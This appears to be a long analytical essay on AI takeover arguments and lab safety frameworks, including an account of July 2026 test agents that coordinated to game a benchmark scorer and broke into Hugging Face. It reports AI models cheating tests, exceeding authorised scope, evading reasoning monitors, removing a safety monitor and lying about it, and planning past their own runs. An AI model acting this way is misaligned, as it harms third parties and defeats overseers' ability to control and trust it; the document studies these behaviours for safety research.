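Several sets of values often fit the same rewards. Suppose an agent loses 10 points whenever its trainer catches it lying, and the trainer catches every lie. "Lying is bad" and "getting caught is bad" then fit its experience equally well. Later, the agent has a chance to gain 1 point by telling a lie that has a 2% chance of being caught. An agent that learned "lying is bad" values the lie at 1 − 10 = −9 and stays honest, while one that learned "getting caught is bad" values it at 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.8 and lies.

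An agent may also attribute a reward to the wrong cause. Byrnes recalls that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies on a date, thought she had found true love, and then came down with flu. An agent's desires may conflict, and it might get rid of one that its designers had included to balance another, much as someone who wants both sweets and good health may throw out all the sweets when they aren't hungry. An agent that understands how it learns may interfere with its own training, as people do when they leave a phone across the room to stop themselves from checking it. The designers may also reward the wrong thing. They might add a reward for curiosity to help the agent learn, and end up with an agent that wants to solve ever harder maths puzzles for as long as the universe lasts.

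Byrnes also discusses changes in an agent's concepts, but he reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Constantin, who thought an agent without stable goals would be ineffective. Byrnes imagines an agent that has served its owners well for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything is conscious, and stops valuing humans above ants. It can still plan as well as before. If this can happen, an agent can be dangerous even if its goals don't survive every change in its concepts, as long as they last long enough for it to act on them.

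In *A case for AGI safety research far in advance*, Byrnes (2021) argues that instrumental convergence could then lead to catastrophe. Suppose a programmer wants her agent to do whatever she wants, and she wants to stop climate change. The agent should work on the climate only because she wants it to, but it may come to want a stable climate as an end in itself. It would then have a reason to keep going after she tells it to stop. Byrnes expects more and more groups to become able to build such agents, with no safer design available and no safe way to test a proposed remedy. Accidents would get worse over some years until people could no longer recover. He argues for starting safety research early because some remedies take decades to develop, and others, such as an agreement to avoid a line of research, get harder as the research advances.

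This is the kind of threat model Shah asked for, because the system people build in the first half is the one that causes the catastrophe in the second. Its weakest part is its account of how people will build that system. A commenter doubted that an agent must keep changing its parameters while in use. GPT-3 suggested that a model could train once on enough varied material and then pick up new ideas from the text it was given. Byrnes was sceptical, but agents that use language models now work through long jobs roughly as the commenter described.

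### Ruthenis's two classes

By late 2023 some researchers were arguing that language models had turned out much tamer than the old risk arguments predicted, so people should worry less. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis accepted the evidence but not the conclusion. He argued that the word "AI" covered two classes of system. The risk arguments concern agents that model the world and plan as humans do, with more processing power and different values, while the reassuring evidence comes from whatever systems current machine learning produces. People also used "AI" for the computer-controlled enemies in a shooting game from 2000, but nobody would study those to learn how a language model works.

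Ruthenis bases the fear of AGI on what humans are like. In his view, more intelligent people are better at getting what they want and at deceiving others, and people with only slightly different values have often been bitter enemies. A more capable system of the same kind could therefore outplan humanity, and might have reason to do so. Sceptics replied that no tiny person is quietly scheming inside a language model. Ruthenis agreed, and took this as a sign that language models would never become AGI.

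In his account, the same limit makes language models safe and keeps them from doing anything revolutionary. He thought developers could scale the models up a thousandfold without them developing agency or ending the world, as long as the training methods stayed the same as those then in use. He still worried that people would misuse the models, for example for mass surveillance. He also thought the larger models wouldn't found new scientific fields by themselves. Since the laboratories want machines that can, he expected them to look for a way past the limit, and to lose the safety when they found one.

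He illustrates this with an optimistic engineer who studies current models and correctly concludes that they are safe. Later she fixes a limitation in the design with a small change. She still thinks of the system as a language model with a tweak, and doesn't notice that the tweak has made one of the assumptions behind her conclusion false. The new system plots against its makers, who don't check for this because they decided long ago that such systems don't plot.

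A weakness of Ruthenis's two classes is that it's hard to tell which one a system belongs to. If we put every harmless model in the safe class and every dangerous one in the other, no observation could count against him. He does say that an AGI, unlike a system in the safe class, privately considers how its possible actions would affect the world and searches for those that best serve its goals. But in 2023, nobody had a reliable way to look inside a large model and check for this.

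### Objections at the time

One critic replied that AI systems no more intelligent than humans could still transform research. If they were cheap and worked a hundred times as fast as people, they could do a year's work in under four days. In that case, a system unable to invent new fields could still do something very important. Another commenter, who largely sided with Ruthenis, answered that such systems could also be dangerous in the familiar ways if they could plot in private. That is true, but the critic's objection still breaks the link Ruthenis made between the limit on danger and the limit on usefulness.

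The same critic also thought that agents might do their dangerous reasoning in writing. A language model runs its network once, in a forward pass, for each token it produces. Suppose a model can plan three steps ahead in one pass, and a theft takes thirty steps. The model would need at least ten passes to plan the theft, and would have to carry its conclusions from one pass to the next through the text. A guard could read that text, so the model couldn't keep the plan secret if the text means what it appears to mean.

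The critic gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to automate research before it could do this sort of planning within a single pass. Another commenter thought this much more likely, because writing out intermediate steps greatly increases what a model can compute, and designs that are cheap to train tend to do only a limited amount of computation in each pass. The commenter compared such a model to a person who does all their conscious thinking as an inner monologue. That person might be an excellent researcher but a terrible schemer if they had to scheme without that monologue. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* makes a similar case for agents that store their goals in ordinary language, because people can read those goals.

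This hope depends on the written reasoning being honest and complete, and a commenter who welcomed the hope pointed out that the field wasn't on course to guarantee either. Ruthenis conceded that his title might have gone too far. He narrowed his main claim to say that current models' forward passes may lack something essential to an AGI's thinking, so an AGI may not share their limitations. That is much easier to defend than the title's "nearly no data". The first critic had suggested that researchers could learn a good deal about future systems from careful experiments that deliberately produce bad behaviour in current ones.

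### More compute or different training?

In December 2023, chatbots learned mainly by predicting text, and developers then adjusted them to give answers people liked. Training has changed a lot since then, and in 2025 every notable laboratory released at least one "reasoning" model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that these models were most useful for running tools, because they could plan a multi-step job, carry it out, and revise the plan as results came in.

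Reinforcement learning on long tasks teaches persistence directly. A model receives a broken program and a set of tests, then reads files, edits code and runs the program until it decides to stop. If the tests pass, training makes the whole sequence of actions more likely. If the model gives up early, it gets no reward. A model trained only to predict text learns from each token separately and never has to recover from its own mistakes. *AI doom highlights* quotes a reader who argues that strong enough reinforcement learning will produce agency and creativity, as evolution did in humans, because both help solve the problems people want solved. This is plausible for persistence but less so for long-range ambition, since a task that ends in a day doesn't reward a model for pursuing longer-term goals.

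Such training also moves language models closer to the system that Byrnes feared, though the two still differ.

| Byrnes's agent | Closest equivalent in a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| World model | Knowledge in the network's parameters |
| Planner | Written reasoning and the use of tools |
| Reward calculator | Automatic tests and other graders during training |
| Value function | No separate part; any preferences are spread through the network |
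| Learning while in use | Notes and earlier text; the parameters usually stay fixed |

Constantin had thought that an advance towards agency would have to come from a few unusual theorists, because large teams are rewarded for improving neural networks incrementally. She hoped that other people could find these theorists and dissuade them. But the large teams began to pursue agency too. By August 2026, Willison (2026) thought that the ability to carry out long sequences of tool use had become the most important characteristic of any model, and Meta was training its model Muse Spark 1.2 together with its own coding agent.

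The effects of the new training and of scale are hard to separate. Meta said that it had greatly increased the compute it spent on coding tasks and had also widened the range of training environments, so it changed the amount and the kind of training at once. Reinforcement learning also works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In a thousand attempts, a small model that solves a task once in a million tries has only a 0.1% chance of producing anything to reward, while a larger one that solves it once in a hundred would produce about ten successes. So scale may have been necessary but not sufficient to produce these agents.

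Epoch AI found a speed-up mainly in subjects where a computer can check the answers, which suggests that training mattered a great deal. If the main cause had been larger models trained on more text, the gains would probably have been spread more evenly across everything people write about.

A better test would take a small and a large model trained only on text, and give a copy of each the same extra training on long tasks. Researchers would then give all four models the same tools and instructions, and see which kept pursuing a goal by working around obstacles, including an attempt to switch them off. If the large text-only model did so and the small one didn't, that would count against Ruthenis's claim. If only the copies with extra training did, that would support it. No developer has announced a text-only model with a thousand times the compute of 2023's best, so nobody has tested his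 claim at the scale he named.

Today's agents therefore don't refute his 2023 claim, which assumed that training would stay the same. They partly support his warning, since anyone who still calls language models safe because of how chatbots behaved in 2023 is repeating his engineer's mistake. But he had imagined a change to the architecture, whereas the biggest change was in what the models learned to do.

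### How the 2025 predictions have fared

In *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025, Ruthenis (2025) predicted, this time without that condition, that none of the known ways to improve AI would be enough to reach AGI. These included reasoning models and coding agents such as Claude Code, so later agents can be evidence against the prediction. He expected continued progress, but not the kind that leads to general intelligence. He thought that reinforcement learning wouldn't carry over well to fields where answers are hard to check, and that models still lost their way on tasks that took them far from anything familiar.

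The prediction that language models would lose their way looks worst in software. *A Bear Case* lists Claude 3.7 among the models that had turned out largely as Ruthenis expected. Little more than a year later, another Claude model had a time horizon at least 16 times as long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR staff member who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence explains that by early March she found her January forecasts of AI's software engineering abilities for that year much too conservative. Ruthenis could reply that a job may take a person many hours and still consist of familiar steps. That is true of some jobs, but it doesn't fit METR's harder debugging tasks very well.

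He has done better on tasks that need judgement, where METR found that models still lagged. So far, this is roughly what we would expect if skills learned on checkable tasks transfer only partly to other tasks.

The evidence on original research is mixed. The METR staff member had also predicted that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she decided she had been wrong after AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems that summer, then found on a closer look that the case was more ambiguous. Proving a theorem is still a long way from founding a field, the standard Ruthenis set in 2023. But if METR's explanation of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is correct, Ruthenis's critic was right that AI could accelerate research without meeting that standard.

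Language models have also done things that nobody authorised. Willison listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies whose models had accidentally attacked other companies by August 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only produce text in response to text. But Anthropic's models were already taking part in security tests, so the break-ins are better evidence that an agent can pursue an assigned goal beyond its proper limits than that it had secretly chosen its own goal.

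GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests is in some ways more revealing, because it resembles one of Byrnes's failures. Trying to solve the problem and trying to get a high score would have earned the same rewards wherever the graders had no loopholes. The model may have learned some of both goals, which lead to different behavior once a loophole appears. Nobody has confirmed that it did. If it did, part of Byrnes's account of how goals go wrong also applies to systems that lack a separate value function and don't learn while in use, and the danger he described depends less on his design than he supposed.

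In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025, Byrnes still expected superintelligence to come from a more brain-like method than language models. He thought a small group could go abruptly from unimpressive results to superintelligence with little further research. Nobody has publicly built such a system, so it's too early to judge the forecast. Better language models are little evidence against it unless they reach superintelligence first, and a slowdown in their progress would do little to reassure Byrnes. Ruthenis holds a similar view in *A Bear Case*, which says that the new approach might come from a major laboratory or a start-up, and that everyone will die by default once somebody finds it.

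But a language model might cause a catastrophe without becoming a true agent. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* predicts that scaling language models will lead to something other than AGI, but suggests that the result might still defeat humanity by combining familiar skills and plans with superhuman speed and billions of copies. Even if its plans stayed coherent for only a century, people could lose control in the first decade. Whether the system was a true agent would still affect how to guard against it. Reading a system's written reasoning may reveal a plot that it has to work out in text, but this would not work on a system like Byrnes's, which can plan without writing anything down.

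## The danger thresholds used by AI laboratories

A developer has to decide whether to release a finished model even if nobody has settled whether it is a true agent. The biggest laboratories base that decision on published safety frameworks, which list some dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and commit the company to certain precautions once a model reaches it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, the frameworks have also served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

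The approach owes a lot to *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development, situational awareness (knowing what kind of system one is and whether one is being tested), and self-proliferation (spreading outside the developer's control). They wanted developers to test both what a model can do and what it tends to do. But their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its goals are bad, so a developer who follows the rule can act on a capability test alone.

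### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It focuses on "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. This is much less severe than the permanent loss of control in Carlsmith's argument, so a model can cross a threshold even if it is far too weak to take over the world.

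Each area has two levels. At High, a model makes an existing danger significantly worse. At Critical, it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. A model is at High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is at Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools but no human help, it can build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, against many well-defended systems that society depends on. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.)
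- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. Experts can then investigate further. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. They still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A committee of company leaders weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

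Under OpenAI's rules, a model rated High generally needs safeguards before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can be measured and could plausibly lead to harm that is severe, not possible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Several of the qualities that worry Carlsmith and Ngo don't meet these criteria in OpenAI's view. It puts long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) in a separate group of "research categories", which have no High or Critical level.

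OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and deals with it through rules on how people may use its products. The framework therefore has no threshold for social manipulation, one of Bostrom's superpowers. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set the safeguards required at each level of capability. GovAI recounts that the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, explaining that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). However, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant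 lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic now mostly responds with an argument instead of a fixed set of safeguards. It publishes regular Risk Reports that explain what dangers its models pose and why it considers its precautions adequate. The policy also has rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access.

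Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and what it calls high-stakes sabotage opportunities. In the February wording, the sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for autonomous, goal-directed work. The worry is that sabotage by such a system could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. This threshold is unusually close to Bengio's three conditions because it includes affordances as well as skill. Testing a model in isolation couldn't show whether a system meets it, because that also depends on what the company has connected the model to. But the threshold concerns what the system could do if something directed it towards sabotage, not how likely it is to try.

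Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, has thresholds called critical capability levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the first level for misalignment if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further precautions, Google DeepMind couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness meant working out and using the details of where the model is running, and stealth meant getting around basic oversight. This threshold is the closest in the three frameworks to Carlsmith's strategic awareness.

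Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that starts with early-warning tests and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews the case for its safety before launch and protects the model more tightly against theft. The April update added lower "tracked" levels in some areas and merged misalignment with AI research. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers this an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

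That objection applies to all three companies, because they write the thresholds, run or commission most of the tests, and decide what the results mean. Not every developer promises to stop, either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies it compared.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided to place the model at the Critical level. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the first model it has placed there.

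Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws were public, so the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became known between June and August 2026, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

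Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that started when someone opened a web page file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to let an ordinary user gain complete control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, because OpenAI described success against only two kinds of target. A strict reader could want the same result for the software that runs a power station or a bank. It still made sense for OpenAI not to wait for a complete survey, because a mistaken Critical rating causes some delay, while a missed one could leave attackers with a weapon that no defender had prepared for.

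Later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) support the rating. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that in December 2026 GPT-6 Astra took over a simulated company network in all 11 runs that weren't interrupted. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Nobody had planted a route for the models to find. But a setup mistake gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI also pointed out that a real attacker would have to get in first, and then avoid or outpace any security team that was watching.

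The Critical rating slowed OpenAI down but did not stop it for long. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after both the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face attack of July. The company required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. Programs that read the model's internal activity check every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computation being monitored.

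The largest training run resumed on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but in November 2026 it was still classifying new models by the same levels. *Path to Astra* lists the safeguards and gives OpenAI's conclusion that they are sufficient, but it sets no general standard that an outsider could compare them with. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made five attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, at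 least one would succeed about 36% of the time. Other safeguards might still catch the attacker, but nobody outside the company can tell what overall failure rate OpenAI would have considered too high.

### Did AI double Anthropic's pace?

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic judged that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's research pace. Its October 2024 policy had set roughly the same threshold, defining a dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so a doubled pace would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, in a year.

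No single test score can settle such a question. It requires a measure of progress, a baseline, and an estimate of how much of any change came from AI and not from more chips or more staff. If the pace is now *r* times the baseline, and AI accounts for a share *s* of the increase, the pace due to AI alone is

1 + *s* × (*r* − 1).

METR's central estimates in its later study inside Anthropic were that the pace had doubled and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Together, these put AI's effect on the pace at a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, just short of a doubling. METR's full range for the speed-up gives factors from 1.24 to 2.6, which lie on both sides of a doubling. Anthropic's judgement is therefore consistent with METR's central estimate, but METR's evidence can't confirm it.

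The choice of baseline could also change the answer. If progress in METR's comparison period, which began in March 2024, was 1.5 times as fast as the earlier average, then doubling that pace would mean tripling the earlier one. People could also disagree about how many months count as "sustained".

The laboratories don't agree on how much acceleration is dangerous. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example of a critical level. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up compared with 2024, lasting several months. A company whose progress had tripled could exceed Google DeepMind's example level but remain well below OpenAI's fivefold threshold.

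OpenAI's High level is lower. A model reaches it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was the first released model that OpenAI judged to have reached it. OpenAI's tests included diagnosing failed research experiments, writing faster programs for its chips, and shortening the training time of a small language model. These tasks are only proxies for helping with real research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers the tests too few to give a great picture, but good enough when combined with the experience of people who use the model at work.

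### A model that went beyond its instructions

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but decided against it in September (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent exceeds its scope if, for example, it has permission to repair one program but changes the settings of another to make the repair easier. This failure reflects what the model tends to do rather than how skilful it is, since a much weaker model might also have crossed its limits and a more skilful one might have stayed within them.

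OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of a requirement it had strengthened in August, when it began to demand more evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company said then that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The Critical level can't explain the decision, because OpenAI released models at that level both before it (GPT-6 Astra, at the start of September) and after it (GPT-6.2 Astra, in November).

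The framework does consider tendencies, but as part of its safeguards. To show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, OpenAI can argue that the model can't act on its own, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch it in time, or that it lacks the access to do damage. These arguments closely resemble Bengio's proposal to remove goals, affordances or intelligence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, welcomed the new attention to misalignment inside the company, but complained that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

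The table compares how the frameworks treat three qualities central to arguments about takeover. It uses Anthropic's wording from February 2026 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of its own | No threshold; covered by safeguards | Capacity for goal-directed work, within the sabotage threshold | No separate threshold |
| Deception | Research categories for sandbagging and undermining safeguards | Capacity for subterfuge, within the sabotage threshold | Stealth, within the misalignment threshold |
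| Strategic awareness | Not listed | Not listed separately | Awareness of its own situation, but not of power in general |

None of the thresholds depends on whether a model wants anything. OpenAI's research categories for sandbagging and undermining safeguards come closest, because OpenAI defines them in terms of "ability and propensity".

The companies do measure tendencies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long alignment chapter, separate from its preparedness chapter, on whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested. In one experiment, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

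This is a large improvement, but it didn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

### Why the laboratories start with capability

One reason, according to OpenAI's published criteria, is that the company tracks only what it can measure. OpenAI also expects attackers to get around a model's refusals, so a model's reluctance to help offers little protection if someone can train it away. In cases of misuse, the user supplies the goal, and the model's own tendencies matter only as an obstacle. Caution is another reason. A developer who follows Shevlane's rule of thumb assumes the worst about a model's goals, and so doesn't have to find out what they are.

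Another reason is statistical. One working exploit is enough to prove that a model can write exploits, but testers can't prove that it will never misbehave, however many runs go well. Suppose a model oversteps its authority in one job out of 10,000. A developer who runs 1,000 realistic tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a million jobs a day, it will overstep its authority in about 100 of them. Most of these cases might be trivial, but a model at the Critical level could do great damage in just one.

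A model that recognises tests makes the problem worse, because its good behaviour in an obvious test reveals little about its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading the systems that monitor its written reasoning. Capability tests can also understate a model's abilities if it holds back. Mowshowitz suspects that this happened in the biology tests, where OpenAI found little progress but one outside group found large improvements. The two groups may instead have tested different skills.

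These are good reasons to begin with capability, and they were probably sufficient while most models were too weak to do severe harm. A developer could then show that a model was below the threshold and postpone the question of its goals. But a capability threshold becomes less useful once every new flagship model is above it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same cyber rating, although the newer model seems moderately more capable. Mowshowitz suggests perhaps testing for a higher level. That would help OpenAI track how much damage a model could do, but it wouldn't have identified what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. To identify that, OpenAI would need a threshold for behaviour, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions in tests that resemble real work, together with evidence that the model can't distinguish those tests from real work.

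OpenAI's proposal to pace AI development by perplexity is even further removed from behaviour. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI systems. The Vanguard USA reports that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 had begun to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

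Pachocki acknowledged that developers use different test data, which makes their figures hard to compare. Even so, the proposal could slow several companies at once, which no company's own framework can do, and it ties the limit to progress in monitoring. Developers would still need to test the behaviour of every model, including those below the limit.

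## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as a test of the definitions

The laboratories' thresholds mostly measure what a model could do if somebody directed it towards harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Investigators later examined the agents' messages and written reasoning, so the case is a rare chance to check which of the proposed dangerous properties a real group of agents had.

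Two detailed accounts of the attack came out on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). For the second, the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them, so many of their counts are estimates.

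### From an impossible task to an outside company

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must build a working attack on a program with a particular flaw. To prove success, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag, and the instructions allow it to use only the specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked this way, which they had not intended.

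From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. It had switched off its usual filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack used an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

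On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave a message where other agents could read it, and asked for ideas. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that OpenAI would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next few days trying to get past that check.

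Some agents hoped to find clues in records of earlier test runs at Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and the next day agents got into the company's production systems. About 700 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they downloaded four private code repositories, among other data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped suddenly early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

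### What the agents were after

The agents' actions are better established than their aims. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 participants that joined the attack during the hour when the most joined. A participant could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
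| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunity came up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents seemed to want mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30% to find solutions or records. Many wanted both, and either would have helped them pass. OpenAI describes the agents more simply as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, so the two accounts differ more about the method than the goal.

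A model's written reasoning can misrepresent its aims, but the agents' mistake provides some separate evidence of what they wanted. They already had a way to produce correct flags and still kept working, which makes sense if they wanted a pass that would survive the check they imagined. If they had mainly wanted control of other people's computers, they would have had little reason to care about the check.

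### Which properties the incident shows

The agents were clearly skilled at hacking. They found flaws that nobody had reported, and went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hacking is one of Carlsmith's examples of an advanced capability, but neither report compares the agents with the best human hackers, which is the level he requires. Their judgement was less impressive. Some believed that Hugging Face might host the programs they had to attack, and the investigators couldn't find out why.

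Planning is also well documented. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board, then divided work on fooling the check among hundreds of others. It sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents planned for what would happen after their own runs ended. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped working, so these agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others afterwards. Many agents, however, joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something useful.

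OpenAI had trained the main model to persist, and it did. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This persistence fits Soares's idea of wanting, but the reports show it only over days and towards a target that the test had supplied.

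The evidence on strategic awareness is mixed. The agents knew they were in a test and that a budget limited how long they could run. They also understood that credentials and internet access would be useful for many purposes, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But Carlsmith's definition also covers power over humans. The reports suggest that the agents planned with an understanding of power over computers, but do not show whether they understood power over people. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. When Hugging Face revoked their access, several only noted that their credentials had stopped working.

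A later episode might provide more evidence about strategic awareness. OpenAI reports that on 19 July its agents gained administrator control over part of the company's research infrastructure. The outside investigators could not examine this because it happened after the period OpenAI had set for their investigation.

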